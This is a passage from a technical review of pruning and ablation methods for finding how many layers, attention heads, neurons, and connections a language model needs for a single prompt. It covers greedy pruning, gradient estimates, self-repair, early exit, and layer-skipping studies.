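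The estimate assumes that the effect of a change grows in proportion to its size. Suppose only two tokens compete and one head raises the margin $m$ from 0 to 6. The probability of the correct token, $1/(1+e^{-m})$, rises from 0.5 to 0.998. At a margin of 6 this curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimated loss from removing the head is $6 \times 0.0025 = 0.015$, while the actual loss is 0.498. Using the margin in place of the probability would give the right answer here, but similar flat stretches occur inside the network, for example where an attention weight is already close to 1. To handle these cases, integrated gradients averages the slope over the path from the ablated value to the intact one. In this example it recovers the loss exactly, but it requires several gradient calculations.

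KL divergence from the full model needs a different treatment. It is zero when nothing has been removed and can't go below zero, so the intact model sits at the bottom of a valley where the slope is zero in every direction. A first-order estimate would give every component a score of 0. Su and colleagues derive the next term of the expansion:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

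Here $\delta$ is the change in the residual stream, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond when the residual stream moves in each direction. The expression is approximated by multiplying the change at each token by the gradient of the loss there, squaring each product, and summing over tokens. Without squaring, positive and negative effects at different tokens can cancel, and the unsquared version ranked layers inconsistently across models.

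Gradients can also replace the ablations in each round of the greedy loop. *GradMAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one forward and one backward pass per round, removes the lowest-scoring layer, and then recomputes the gradients, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of removals. With a quarter of LLaMA2-7B's layers removed, selection took 123 seconds, compared with 802 for greedy search by actual removal, and perplexity was about the same (21.5 against 21.8). *GradMAP* scores each layer by the size of the gradients for its weights. The score does not include how far the layer's output would move, so it does not estimate sensitivity as defined by the formula above, and its success with whole layers may not carry over to heads or connections.

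Checking every subset shows most clearly how much accuracy a gradient ranking can lose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, did this for the 12 heads in the last layer of an image classifier, keeping 3, 6 or 9 of them. The best subsets had a 62% to 81% lower KL divergence from the full model than the subsets chosen by first-order scores did. The gap arises both because first-order scores are approximate and because they ignore how the heads act in combination.

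### Why the result is only an upper bound

Even with exact scores, measured again after every removal, greedy pruning can miss the smallest subnetwork. Take three components, P, Q and R, with these margins:

| Components left on | Margin |
|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 3 |
| Q and R | 3 |
| P and R | 2.5 |
| P and Q | 2.5 |
| P | 2 |
| Q | −1 |
| R | −1 |

Removing P changes nothing, while removing Q or R lowers the margin by 0.5, so the search removes P first. It then can't remove Q or R, because either one alone gives a margin of −1. The search stops with two components, although P alone gives the right answer with a margin of 2. Every score was correct. The search failed because each score measured the effect of only the next removal, and removing P first ruled out the better solution.

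The gap can be as large as one likes. If a hundred components that work only together took the place of Q and R, greedy pruning could again remove P at no cost and be left with a hundred components where one would do. In the notation of the first section,

$$k(x,\varepsilon) \le |S_{\text{greedy}}|$$

and nothing in the procedure tells the experimenter how close the two sides are.

Comparisons between search methods suggest that the gap is often large for connections. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives each connection an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and trains all of these weights together by gradient descent, with a penalty that pushes them towards 0. The model's own weights stay fixed. The paper compares this method with a greedy search and a gradient ranking on a varied version of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Its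 circuits had 2.65 times fewer connections than those from the next-best method and matched the model's output equally well. They still give only an upper bound, so the true minimum may be smaller.

### When later components compensate

When an experimenter removes a component from a language model, later components sometimes compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) describes two well-known examples. In the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup heads that copy the name when the heads that normally do so are turned off. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described a similar response more generally and called it the hydra effect.

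This can happen without any part of the network detecting the damage. If an early head normally writes a signal that suppresses a later head, the later head becomes active when that signal disappears. Normalisation can also compensate, because it scales up the remaining terms when a large one is removed.

Sensitivity therefore measures what the model loses after other components compensate, which can be much less than the removed component's contribution. Suppose the margin starts at −1 and a main head adds 3. A backup head adds 1 when the main head is on and 3.5 when it is off. The full margin, with both heads on, is 3.

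| Heads left on | Margin | Change from full model |
|---|---|---|
| Main and backup | 3 | – |
| Backup only | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Main only | 2 | 1 |

The main head contributes three quarters of the heads' combined effect on the answer in the full model, but its score is half that of the backup, so greedy pruning removes the main head and keeps the backup. The resulting subnetwork is sufficient and as small as possible, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know which head produced the answer in the full model. Rescoring can't prevent this, because the first round's scores accurately measure the effect of removing each head.

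Self-repair can also lead the search to remove the backup head and keep the main one. If the backup adds nothing while the main head is on, its score is 0 and the search removes it early. The main head's score then rises to its full contribution, so the search keeps it. Which head remains depends on the order of removal, which may depend on small differences in score.

Chen and colleagues measure a related kind of redundancy. They switch off one head, rescale another in the same layer by whatever factor best restores the output on that input, and record the fraction of the damage this repairs. For example, if switching off the first head moved the output by 0.10 and the best rescaling of the second reduced that to 0.06, the fraction would be 40%. On average, the best substitute head repaired 27% of the damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 44% in the 14-billion-parameter version. The figure also rose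 when each head had only two candidate substitutes, so the greater choice of heads in larger models doesn't fully explain the increase. Because the experimenter does the rescaling, this measures the layer's spare capacity, which the model may not use by itself.

The best substitute for a component depends on the input. In an image classifier, the substitute that was most often best for a head was the best one on only 31% of 32 images. A component that another can replace on one prompt may have no replacement on the next, so measuring redundancy on the prompt itself is more reliable than using a list of redundant components from other inputs.

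### From single weights to heads, layers and connections

The idea of removing whatever the loss is least sensitive to comes from *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), in which LeCun, Denker and Solla pruned single weights from much smaller networks. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) describes their method as a sensitivity analysis based on a Taylor expansion of the loss. The loss is near a minimum at the end of training, so the first-order term is close to zero, for the same reason as with KL divergence, and the score comes from the second-order term. For a weight $w_k$, that term is $\tfrac12 h_{kk} w_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the curvature of the loss in that weight. A large weight can be unimportant if the loss curves only slightly in its direction.

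Michel and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to attention heads, using first-order estimates of each head's importance. According to *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning methods, an iterative greedy process removed 20% to 40% of the heads with an insignificant loss of quality. The purpose was still to make one smaller model for all inputs.

Conmy and colleagues (2023) turned greedy removal into a tool for finding circuits, called ACDC. It removes connections rather than whole components, and replaces their values with values from a corrupted prompt. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, it also uses a different removal rule, testing each connection and deleting any whose removal changes the chosen measure by less than a threshold. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of connections instead of its square. This is still impractical for a model such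 as CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million connections between its components.

ACDC doesn't look for the lowest-scoring connection, so its result can depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose P, Q and R from the example are connections and the threshold is 0.6. If ACDC tests P first, it removes P with no effect and then has to keep Q and R. If it tests Q first, it removes Q with an effect of 0.5, then R with a further effect of 0.5, and keeps only P. A lucky order therefore finds the minimum that the full greedy loop misses. The threshold also limits only the effect of each removal, so many small effects can add up to a large one.

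Edge attribution patching, by Syed and colleagues (2023), replaces ACDC's trial removals with the first-order estimate. It scores all connections in one step and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Bhaskar and colleagues object that the scores don't account for which other connections are present, so the method has the weaknesses of both gradient estimation and scoring only once.

Researchers who wanted faster models separately developed greedy removal of whole layers. SLEB (Song et al., 2024) uses the loop from the start of this section but scores each removal by the pruned model's perplexity. Jo and colleagues timed this method in the comparison above. Perplexity measures performance rather than distance from the full model, so SLEB will remove a layer that was making predictions worse, whereas under the original score that improvement would count as a change in the output. *FinerCut* compares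 outputs instead of perplexity. It treats each layer's attention and MLP blocks as separate candidates and removes those that alter the model's output least. Attention blocks were easier to remove than MLP blocks, and Llama3-70B kept 99% of its performance without 34 of its 80 attention blocks.

The same loop works on non-transformer architectures if each layer adds its output to a running sum. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) repeatedly removes the layer whose absence lowers accuracy least, and about half the layers can be removed with minimal effect on task performance.

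More recent work combines pruning heads with finding circuits. Gabetni and colleagues use HeadMap, a method by Wang and colleagues (2025), to identify the attention heads that matter most for estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are, and remove the rest. HeadMap needs a suitable validation set, and when none is available they use first-order scores instead. In either case, the remaining heads have to work for a whole dataset.

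### Searches on a single prompt

Two recent methods search on one prompt at a time, and each departs from the basic loop. Hochman and colleagues study prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They ask which layers have to process the tokens of the name, and leave the other tokens alone. The steps are:

1. Find the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. To test a layer, copy its output at the name's tokens into all the later layers and check that the model still answers "German".
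2. Start from the name's embedding and feed it directly into the latest possible layer, up to that limit, that still leads to "German". The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English".
3. Take the output of the layer just reached and again make the longest skip that preserves the answer.
4. Stop at the limit from step 1, or earlier if the name needs no more processing.

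In their illustration, a skip from the embedding to layer 5 fails and the model answers "English". A skip to layer 4 works, and the next skip goes from there to layer 8. The search is greedy because it makes the longest possible skip each time, but it builds up a set of layers from nothing instead of removing layers from the full model. It uses the top-token criterion and doesn't rank layers by sensitivity. The researchers ran it on 2,000 prompts for each of two models.

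Hochman and colleagues describe the resulting paths as minimal, meaning every layer in them is essential. The search does not recheck the early layers after choosing the later ones. It relies on the assumption that if a skip fails while all the later layers are running, it would also fail with some of them skipped. This is plausible but not certain, because removing one component often changes the effect of another. Hochman and colleagues also point out that a minimal path need not be the shortest. On about four prompts in five, a second search that allowed later layers found a different path for the same fact, and these alternatives were longer on average.

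*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies greedy removal to a smaller target, the weight that one attention head gives to one earlier token. The scores that determine this weight are sums of contributions from earlier in the network. The method ranks the contributions once, by integrated gradients, then removes them in order, starting with the most important, until the attention weight falls to a set threshold. It returns the removed contributions, so it searches for what is necessary for the attention weight rather than what is sufficient. Each step only subtracts a term and reapplies the softmax, without running the model again.

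Other studies run only the first round of the loop on a prompt. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skips one layer at a time and records the change in every later layer and in the output. Layers in the second half of the network had little influence on later layers' computations but mattered just as much for the prediction. If this holds, removing a late layer should change the remaining layers' scores less than removing an early one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) selects attention heads using importance scores from a single pair of correct and corrupted sentences, which it distinguishes from scores averaged over many versions of a task.

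The methods differ both in how they score and in what they score on:

| Method | What it removes | How it scores | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pruning (2019) | Attention heads | First-order estimates | Average over a dataset |
| ACDC | Connections | Actual removals, each tested once | Average over a task's prompts |
| Edge attribution patching | Connections | First-order estimates, made once | Average over a task's prompts |
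| SLEB | Layers | Actual removals, repeated every round | Average over sample text |
| Liu and colleagues | Layers | Gradient sizes, recomputed every round | Average over 128 Wikipedia extracts |
| Hochman and colleagues | Layers, at the name's tokens | Longest skip that keeps the answer | One prompt |
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | Contributions to one attention weight | Integrated gradients, computed once | One prompt |

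Scoring components on a single prompt avoids two problems with averaging over a dataset. First, an average can hide a component that matters on only a few prompts. If removing a head raises the loss by 3 on one prompt in a hundred and does nothing on the others, its average score is only 0.03, and greedy pruning will remove it early. Second, effects in opposite directions can cancel. Michaud and colleagues average the change in loss over the dataset and then take the absolute value, so a neuron whose removal lowers the loss by 1 on half of the examples and raises it by 1 on the rest scores 0, even though it affects every example.

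A component's score on a single prompt is noisy, even though repeating the run with the same ablation method gives the same number apart from rounding. The score may depend on accidents that averaging over prompts would smooth out, such as which name happens to be in the corrupted prompt. With only one prompt, the errors of a gradient estimate don't average out either. When hundreds of components have scores near zero, tiny differences decide which is removed first, and through the interactions described above they can decide which components survive. Wu and Barez deal with noisy scores by using Best-of-N sampling, which generates several candidate circuits for a prompt and keeps the best. Choosing among many candidates by how well they reproduce one answer risks selecting a mask that fits the answer rather than the way the model computes it.

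## How many layers one prompt needs

Layers are the easiest components to search because even a large model has only a few dozen. Researchers first pruned layers statically, removing the same ones for every input. Those results already give an upper bound on how many layers an ordinary question needs.

### Layers that a model can lose on every prompt

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven open models with between 32 and 80 layers. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured how far it turns the residual stream, comparing the last token's vector before and after the block:

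$$d(x^{\,l}, x^{\,l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x^{\,l}\cdot x^{\,l+n}}{\lVert x^{\,l}\rVert\,\lVert x^{\,l+n}\rVert}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and 0.5 if it turns by a right angle. They averaged this distance over sample text and removed the block with the smallest average.

Gromov and colleagues then tested the shortened models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after they removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. They also tried a short round of fine-tuning, which they call healing. A healed model has new weights, so it is no longer a subnetwork of the original, but healing delayed the fall only slightly.

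This is partly because each block adds to a running sum, the residual stream, so removing a block that adds little leaves the next layer's input nearly unchanged. Vectors from neighbouring layers were most alike deep in the network, except at the final layer, which changes the vector a lot. Removing an early layer is riskier because it alters the sum that every later layer works on.

Other studies place the tolerant region in the middle of the network. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) cites Sun and colleagues (2024) and Lad and colleagues (2025) for a division into distinct early layers, distinct final layers, and middle layers that share a representation. This would let one middle layer work on a vector that normally goes to another. Westerhoff and colleagues also skipped every run of consecutive layers, short or long,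 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. On a set of multiple-choice questions, accuracy collapsed when the run included layers on both sides of layer 6. Skipping was still harmful in the middle, and made little difference only after layer 25. The tolerant region therefore varies between models, but it never seems to include the first few layers.

Some prompt-specific sparsity is unsurprising if a model stays accurate after losing a fixed set of layers. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly, and still answers 70% correctly after losing half its layers. At most 30% of the questions can have gone from right to wrong, so at least 40% were right both times. For each of these, the remaining half of the layers suffices, even though it wasn't chosen for that question. Experiments on single prompts therefore have to show that a set of layers chosen for one prompt can be smaller than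 a set that works for all of them.

How many layers a model can lose also depends on what it has to produce. On ordinary web text, the healed models' next-token loss rose steadily with each layer removed, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Performance on two reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K (math word problems) and HellaSwag, dropped with any amount of pruning. A pruned model still answers a multiple-choice question correctly as long as it scores the right option above the other three, but a worked solution needs many correct tokens in a row, and each mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues.

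Gromov and colleagues suggest that the early layers store knowledge while the deeper ones do higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning. They also say that training may fail to make good use of the deeper layers. But *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that late layers still mattered for the prediction.

### Stopping early

Early stopping, or early exit, runs the layers in order and ends as soon as the answer seems settled. In *Not All Layers of LLMs Are Necessary During Inference*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present AdaInfer, which reads off a prediction after every layer. A small classifier uses the leading token's probability and its lead over the second token to decide whether to stop. They trained the classifier to recognise the layers at which the leading token already matches the last layer's choice.

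In Llama2-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping after about 21 layers gave nearly the same accuracy as the full model on SST-2, a task of labelling film-review sentences as positive or negative. The exit point varied between sentences. "I like Camera A" took 18 layers, and "Camera A is better than Camera B in picture quality" took about 24. Across tasks, AdaInfer used these numbers of layers on average:

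| Task | Llama2-7B (of 32) | Llama2-13B (of 40) | OPT-13B (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 20.6 | 22.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 26.8 | 31.2 | 34.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 27.9 | 34.6 | 33.3 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 28.9 | 36.4 | 32.4 |
| AG News (sorting news by topic) | 29.2 | 34.0 | 39.0 |

Llama2-7B's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the full model's on every task except SQuAD, where it fell from 48.1% to 45.8%. Llama2-13B lost more, including 3.3 points on sentiment and 4.6 on SQuAD, so the paper's headline claim of less than 1% loss doesn't hold for every model and task.

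Early stopping can keep only consecutive layers, starting from the first. If a prompt needed only layers 1 to 5 and layer 30, the model would still have to run all 30. The exit layer is therefore an upper bound, possibly a loose one, on the number of layers the prompt needs. Early stopping also drops the final layer, which Gromov and colleagues advise never removing. Skipping layers in the middle avoids both problems, but the layers after the gap then receive a vector unlike those they received in training.

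Fan and colleagues also tested Llama2-7B with its last three layers removed for every prompt. Accuracy barely changed on CommonsenseQA (53.2% against 53.5% for the full model), where the model only has to choose an option. On SQuAD, where it has to produce a passage of text or mark the question as unanswerable, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 14.3%. AdaInfer scored 45.8% on SQuAD while running fewer layers on average than the shortened model. Apparently, most SQuAD prompts could stop well before layer 29, but others needed the three layers that the fixed cut removed.

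### Choosing layers for a prompt

*Just-in-time Pruning of Large Prompted Language Models* (Bareiß, 2024), a master's thesis at Stuttgart, skips blocks just before a prompt runs and restores them afterwards. Skipping a block takes only a switch in the code. A prompt here is a template with five worked examples and a slot for the new input. Bareiß prunes greedily by gradient scores averaged over 256 inputs, rescores after each removal, and stops when the model has lost 5% of its advantage over always giving the most common answer.

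The table gives the percentage of components removed by that point, averaged over three templates for each task. GPT-2-XL has no result for MRPC because the full model did no better than always giving the most common answer.

| Model and component | COPA (cause and effect) | MRPC (paraphrases) | PIQA (physical common sense) | SST-2 (sentiment) | Web Questions (open answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
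| Mistral-7B, layers | 7 | 4 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B, attention blocks | 38 | 6 | 31 | 34 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B, MLP blocks | 9 | 5 | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-2-XL, layers | 9 | – | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-2-XL, attention blocks | 12 | – | 39 | 32 | 17 |
| GPT-2-XL, MLP blocks | 36 | – | 16 | 2 | 5 |

Mistral-7B could lose only one or two of its 32 layers on most tasks, but about seven on sentiment. Removing layers by score reached 23% of layers on sentiment, while random removal reached only 9%, so the scores carried information about the task. In Mistral-7B, the layers near the two ends had the highest scores, and the middle layers had lower scores that were similar to one another.

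The low counts come partly from the stopping rule, which ended the search at the first failure. When Bareiß kept pruning GPT-2-XL past that point, accuracy sometimes recovered after a further removal. The share of removable layers rose from 9% to 34% on COPA and from 2% to 14% on sentiment.

Bareiß also tried to repair the pruned models by scaling the remaining blocks' outputs by learned factors. This let GPT-2-XL lose another 51% of its layers on sentiment, and Mistral-7B another 12%. The scaling alters the model, so the repaired versions don't count as subnetworks, but they suggest that some of the damage came from a mismatch between the remaining layers rather than the loss of information they needed.

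Because one set of layers had to serve every input to a template, a set chosen for a single input could be smaller. Wee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*, tested the most direct way of choosing such a set. They took SLEB, the greedy layer-pruning method from the previous section, and gave it only the user's prompt to work with. It removed seven of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1-8B. The table shows accuracy in per cent on six tasks, alongside ordinary SLEB and their own method, PuDDing:

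| Model | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | BoolQ | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 53.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 74.9 |
| SLEB on Wikipedia text | 34.9 | 66.3 | 49.1 | 61.6 | 74.4 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| SLEB on the prompt | 33.4 | 50.6 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 52.6 |
| PuDDing | 41.5 | 67.1 | 62.0 | 62.9 | 73.9 | 64.2 | 61.9 |

Greedy pruning on the single prompt did worse on average than removing the same seven layers for every prompt. Wee and colleagues had expected this, and suggest that one prompt doesn't contain enough information to rank the layers. Greedy pruning is also slow, because removing seven of the 32 layers takes 203 runs of the model. At the speed they measured on an A100 processor, those runs would take roughly 25 seconds for a 128-token prompt, while the full model can read the prompt and write 128 tokens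 in 3.3 seconds.

This is a direct test of greedy layer pruning on single prompts, but it is weak evidence about how many layers a prompt needs. SLEB scores each removal by how well the pruned model predicts the text it is given. Given only the question, it presumably keeps the layers that best predict the question's words, which may not be the layers that determine the answer. The greedy loop in the previous section scores each removal by how much the model's answer changes, which would be a much closer test of how many layers the prompt needs. The poor result is therefore evidence against using SLEB's score on a single prompt, but it doesn't show whether each prompt has a good set of 25 layers.

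Bareiß got around the shortage of data by having the model write 256 inputs for each template and pruning on those instead of real ones. The share of whole layers he could remove from Mistral-7B changed by at most four percentage points. The generated examples contained mistakes, including a wrong answer about who produced a television series, but were good enough for ranking layers.

PuDDing chooses which layers to omit for each prompt without running a search at the time of use. Wee and colleagues first found ten sets of layers to omit, using two loss functions on each of five tasks. They then trained a small network, called a router, to predict from the prompt which set would do the least harm if omitted. They did this partly because the best choice depends on the task. Removing layer 29 instead of layer 30 lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading task, from about 62% to 38%, but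 slightly raised it on PIQA and WinoGrande.

PuDDing's 4.7-point lead over ordinary SLEB can't all be credited to prompt-specific choice, because its ten sets came from the training data of five of the tested tasks, while SLEB had only Wikipedia text. PuDDing still did better on BoolQ, which was not one of those five tasks. But all the pruned models scored far below the full one. On MMLU, SLEB reduced LLaMA 3.1-8B from 63.5% to 23.8%, about the level of guessing, and PuDDing reached only 39.0%. The seven removed layers are 22% of the model, a share that Llama-2 could lose with little harm in the earlier experiments.

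### Searching for a shorter path

A more flexible search can undo its mistakes. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) gives each question its own path through the layers, called a chain of layers, or CoLa. A path may skip a block of up to four layers or run it several times. A Monte Carlo tree search starts with the layers in their ordinary order, tries an edit, and runs the model. Correct answers get a reward of 1, and longer paths are penalized. The search spends most of its 200 attempts per question on edits that have worked before, but also tries some that it has rarely tried.

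Li and colleagues ran this search on LLaMA-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and on OLMoE, a mixture of experts. For more than 75% of the questions that a model already answered correctly, they found a correct path with fewer layers. The same search also turned many wrong answers into right ones, which raises a separate question about what we can conclude from such paths. The savings were moderate. In the 8-billion-parameter models, the shortest 5% of correct paths averaged 22.5 to 25 layers, which is at least 70% of the usual depth.

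The 75% figure overstates how often the shorter path does what the full model does. Some of the questions came from ARC, a multiple-choice test. A damaged model guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten such paths is right is $1 - 0.75^{10} = 94\%$. A search with 200 attempts and access to the right answer can easily find a short path that gives the right letter by chance. It would be much harder to match the full model's probabilities across all the options by chance.

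Answers to open-ended mathematics questions are harder to guess. In a follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026), Li, Li and Zhou searched for paths through four models on DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems at five difficulty levels. Of the questions the full models got right, 71.9% had a shorter path that was also correct. Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the work with their own search, six models and 10,000 problems. In five of the models, between 50.5% and 91% of the problems the search could solve had a correct path shorter than the full model, depending on difficulty. In the sixth, a mixture of experts, the share was 39% to 45%. These shares include problems that the full model got wrong.

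On open answers, a path can pass the test because it makes the model terser. The models could write only 50 tokens, and Qwen3-32B often ran out of space before reaching its answer. One fixed path raised its accuracy at the second level from 51.6% to 62.0%, which Westerhoff and colleagues attribute to quicker answers, not better reasoning. A path may also run some layers twice, so a shorter path isn't always a subnetwork that a mask could produce. Running each of its layers once might give a different answer.

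CoLa almost never skipped the first few layers, which is consistent with results from static pruning. It skipped mostly middle layers in the smaller models, and both middle and late layers in the larger ones. Westerhoff and colleagues similarly found that successful edits to Qwen3-8B rarely involved the layers around layer 6, where skipping blocks had caused a collapse in their experiment.

Finding a short path by trial does not mean it can be predicted in advance. In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues train a router to predict a path from the question, and they report that it raises accuracy, often with fewer layers. In the reproduction, the gain came from repairing the format of the answers, and one fixed path for all questions did better than the router. When the prompt already ensured the right format, the router's first choice was always the full model, for every combination of model,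 difficulty level and search run.

### The layers that retrieve one fact

In their path study, Hochman and colleagues examine the narrower question of which layers have to process a person's name before the model can recall a fact about that person. Their search, described in the previous section, makes the longest skips that preserve the answer, using activations for another person in the skipped layers.

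They took the prompts from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and kept only those on which the model correctly predicted a one-token answer. The averages below count the embedding as a step in the path, and number the layers from 0:

| Measure | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer the name needs | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
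| Layers skipped on the main path | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Not counting the embedding, retrieving a name takes about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. Nearly all the saving comes from stopping early. In LLaMA, the path skips about 26 layers after the name is ready and less than one before. The paper's title calls retrieval non-contiguous, which fits Qwen much better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the main paths have no gap.

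"Stopping" here means that the name's vector stays fixed after its last necessary layer. All the later layers still run on the other tokens and can use that vector. Suppose a prompt has eight tokens, two of them in the name, and the model has 32 layers, for a total of 256 layer-token pairs. Skipping 27 layers for the two name tokens removes 54 pairs, or 21%. The result is strong evidence that names need little processing for a given fact, but much weaker evidence about how many layers the whole prompt needs.

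No single layer seems to do the retrieval. Hochman and colleagues took the finished vector from the end of the path and gave it to all the later layers, while every earlier layer held the other person's data. LLaMA still lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%. In those cases, the layers along the path were contributing something that the finished vector lacked. A further test traced part of this contribution to attention. In about half of LLaMA's main paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass correct information about the name directly to later tokens. The finished vector was still necessary, because replacing it with the other person's changed the answer more than 99% of the time.

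The evidence for redundancy is that the second search found alternative paths for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues then joined the beginning of a main path to the end of its alternative, which produced at least one more working path for about a third of the prompts in each model. The search tried only a small fraction of the possible sets of layers, so the true redundancy is probably greater. It is unclear whether the model uses these later paths in ordinary operation, and the researchers think they may be leftovers from training.

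To check whether false information in the skipped layers had distorted the paths, the researchers repeated the search with the name's own most recent vector in those layers. The main paths hardly changed, averaging 5.88 steps in LLaMA instead of 5.91. The alternative paths were about as long as before but ended several layers deeper, at layer 17.7 in LLaMA and 20.9 in Qwen. The number of layers a fact needs therefore seems fairly stable under this change, but the position of the alternative paths depends on which vectors are used in the skipped layers.

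Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the best layer for changing a fact is often different from the layer where standard methods locate it. Hochman and colleagues use the results above to explain why. If several layers have to transform the name in turn, an edit could work at any necessary step, including one that doesn't store the fact.

### Do harder prompts need more layers?

Models exit earlier on sentiment than on MMLU, and Fan and colleagues conclude from this that easy prompts need fewer layers. The idea is plausible and much of the evidence seems to fit it, but the other tasks fit less well. Llama2-7B used slightly more layers to sort news by topic than to answer MMLU questions, although it got 80% of the news items right and only 43% of the MMLU questions. OPT-13B stopped earlier on MMLU than on news, yet its MMLU accuracy of 23.6% was no better than guessing. An early exit shows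 that the prediction has settled, which can happen even when the model does no better than chance. The two sentences about cameras are an illustration and can't establish a trend within a task.

DART-Math allows a closer comparison because its problems are graded by difficulty. Li and colleagues measured what share of the solvable problems a model could solve only by repeating layers, and what share only by skipping them. Both shares rose with difficulty in most of their models. Westerhoff and colleagues tested six models and found the same rise for repetition in most of them and for skipping in four.

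But these shares also rise because models fail harder problems more often, and any solvable problem that the full model gets wrong needs some change to the path. In the reproduction, the full Qwen3-8B solved 48.2% of the easiest problems, and the search raised this to 88.5%, so about 46% of the solvable problems needed a change. At the hardest level, the figures were 9.4% and 46.7%, so about 80% needed one. The increase would appear even if every problem that the full model solved needed the same number of layers.

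LLaMA-3.2-3B supports this reading. In the reproduction, it did slightly better on the hardest problems than on the easiest, and its shares fell instead of rising as difficulty increased. Both groups of researchers attribute the exception to a mismatch between the dataset's difficulty levels and how hard the problems are for this model. A fairer test would use only problems the full model solves, allow skipping layers but not repeating them, and compare the smallest sufficient set of layers at each difficulty level.

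Other results suggest that difficulty is only one of several influences. Hochman and colleagues found that some general facts, such as which continent a place is on, needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as where a company has its headquarters, but the order often differed between LLaMA and Qwen. The wording around a question can matter more than the question itself. On Web Questions, Bareiß could remove 58% of GPT-2-XL's attention blocks with one of his three templates, but none with the other two. The templates differed only in their five worked examples.

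## How many attention heads and neurons one prompt needs

A prompt that needs nearly every layer may still need only a small part of each one. A layer in a large model has dozens of attention heads and tens of thousands of neurons. *Deja Vu* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the first large-scale claim about these components, the contextual sparsity hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, for any input, a small set of a pretrained model's heads and neurons gives approximately the same output as the whole model, and this set changes with the input.

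### A test with two passes

Greedy pruning is out of the question at this scale. OPT-175B, the largest model in the study, has about 4.7 million neurons, and the full greedy loop would take some 11 trillion passes for one prompt. Liu and colleagues used two:

1. Run the full model on the input and record which heads and neurons have outputs with a large norm (the length of the vector that the component adds to the residual stream).
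2. Run the model again on the same input with only those heads and neurons.

Liu and colleagues did this with OPT models of 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters, on data that included multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia text. The second pass gave similar predictions or performance with up to 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons left out. OPT-175B has twice as many parameters in its MLP blocks as in its attention blocks, so leaving out the maximum of both would remove $(0.80 + 2\times 0.95)/3 = 90\%$ of the parameters. They report about 85% overall, presumably because not every layer reaches the maximum.

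The norm is a crude measure of how much a head or neuron matters. A head can write a long vector in a direction that has no effect on the next token, and a neuron with a small output can change the prediction when the top tokens are nearly tied. The norm still gives a valid upper bound on the number of heads and neurons a prompt needs, as long as the second pass reproduces the output. The comparison of outputs is the looser part of the test, because "similar performance" on a dataset is a weaker standard than a small distance between the two distributions on each prompt.

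The sparsity of attention heads surprised Liu and colleagues, though that of neurons did not. They explain it by looking at what individual heads attend to. Given the prompt "This fruit shipping company provide different vehicle options like car and", the model should predict "truck". Two of the three heads they display put most of their weight on "like" and "shipping", while the third spreads its weight fairly evenly over the prompt. Leaving out heads like the third did not affect the prediction. These heads also tend to have small output norms, perhaps because the vectors they average partly cancel.

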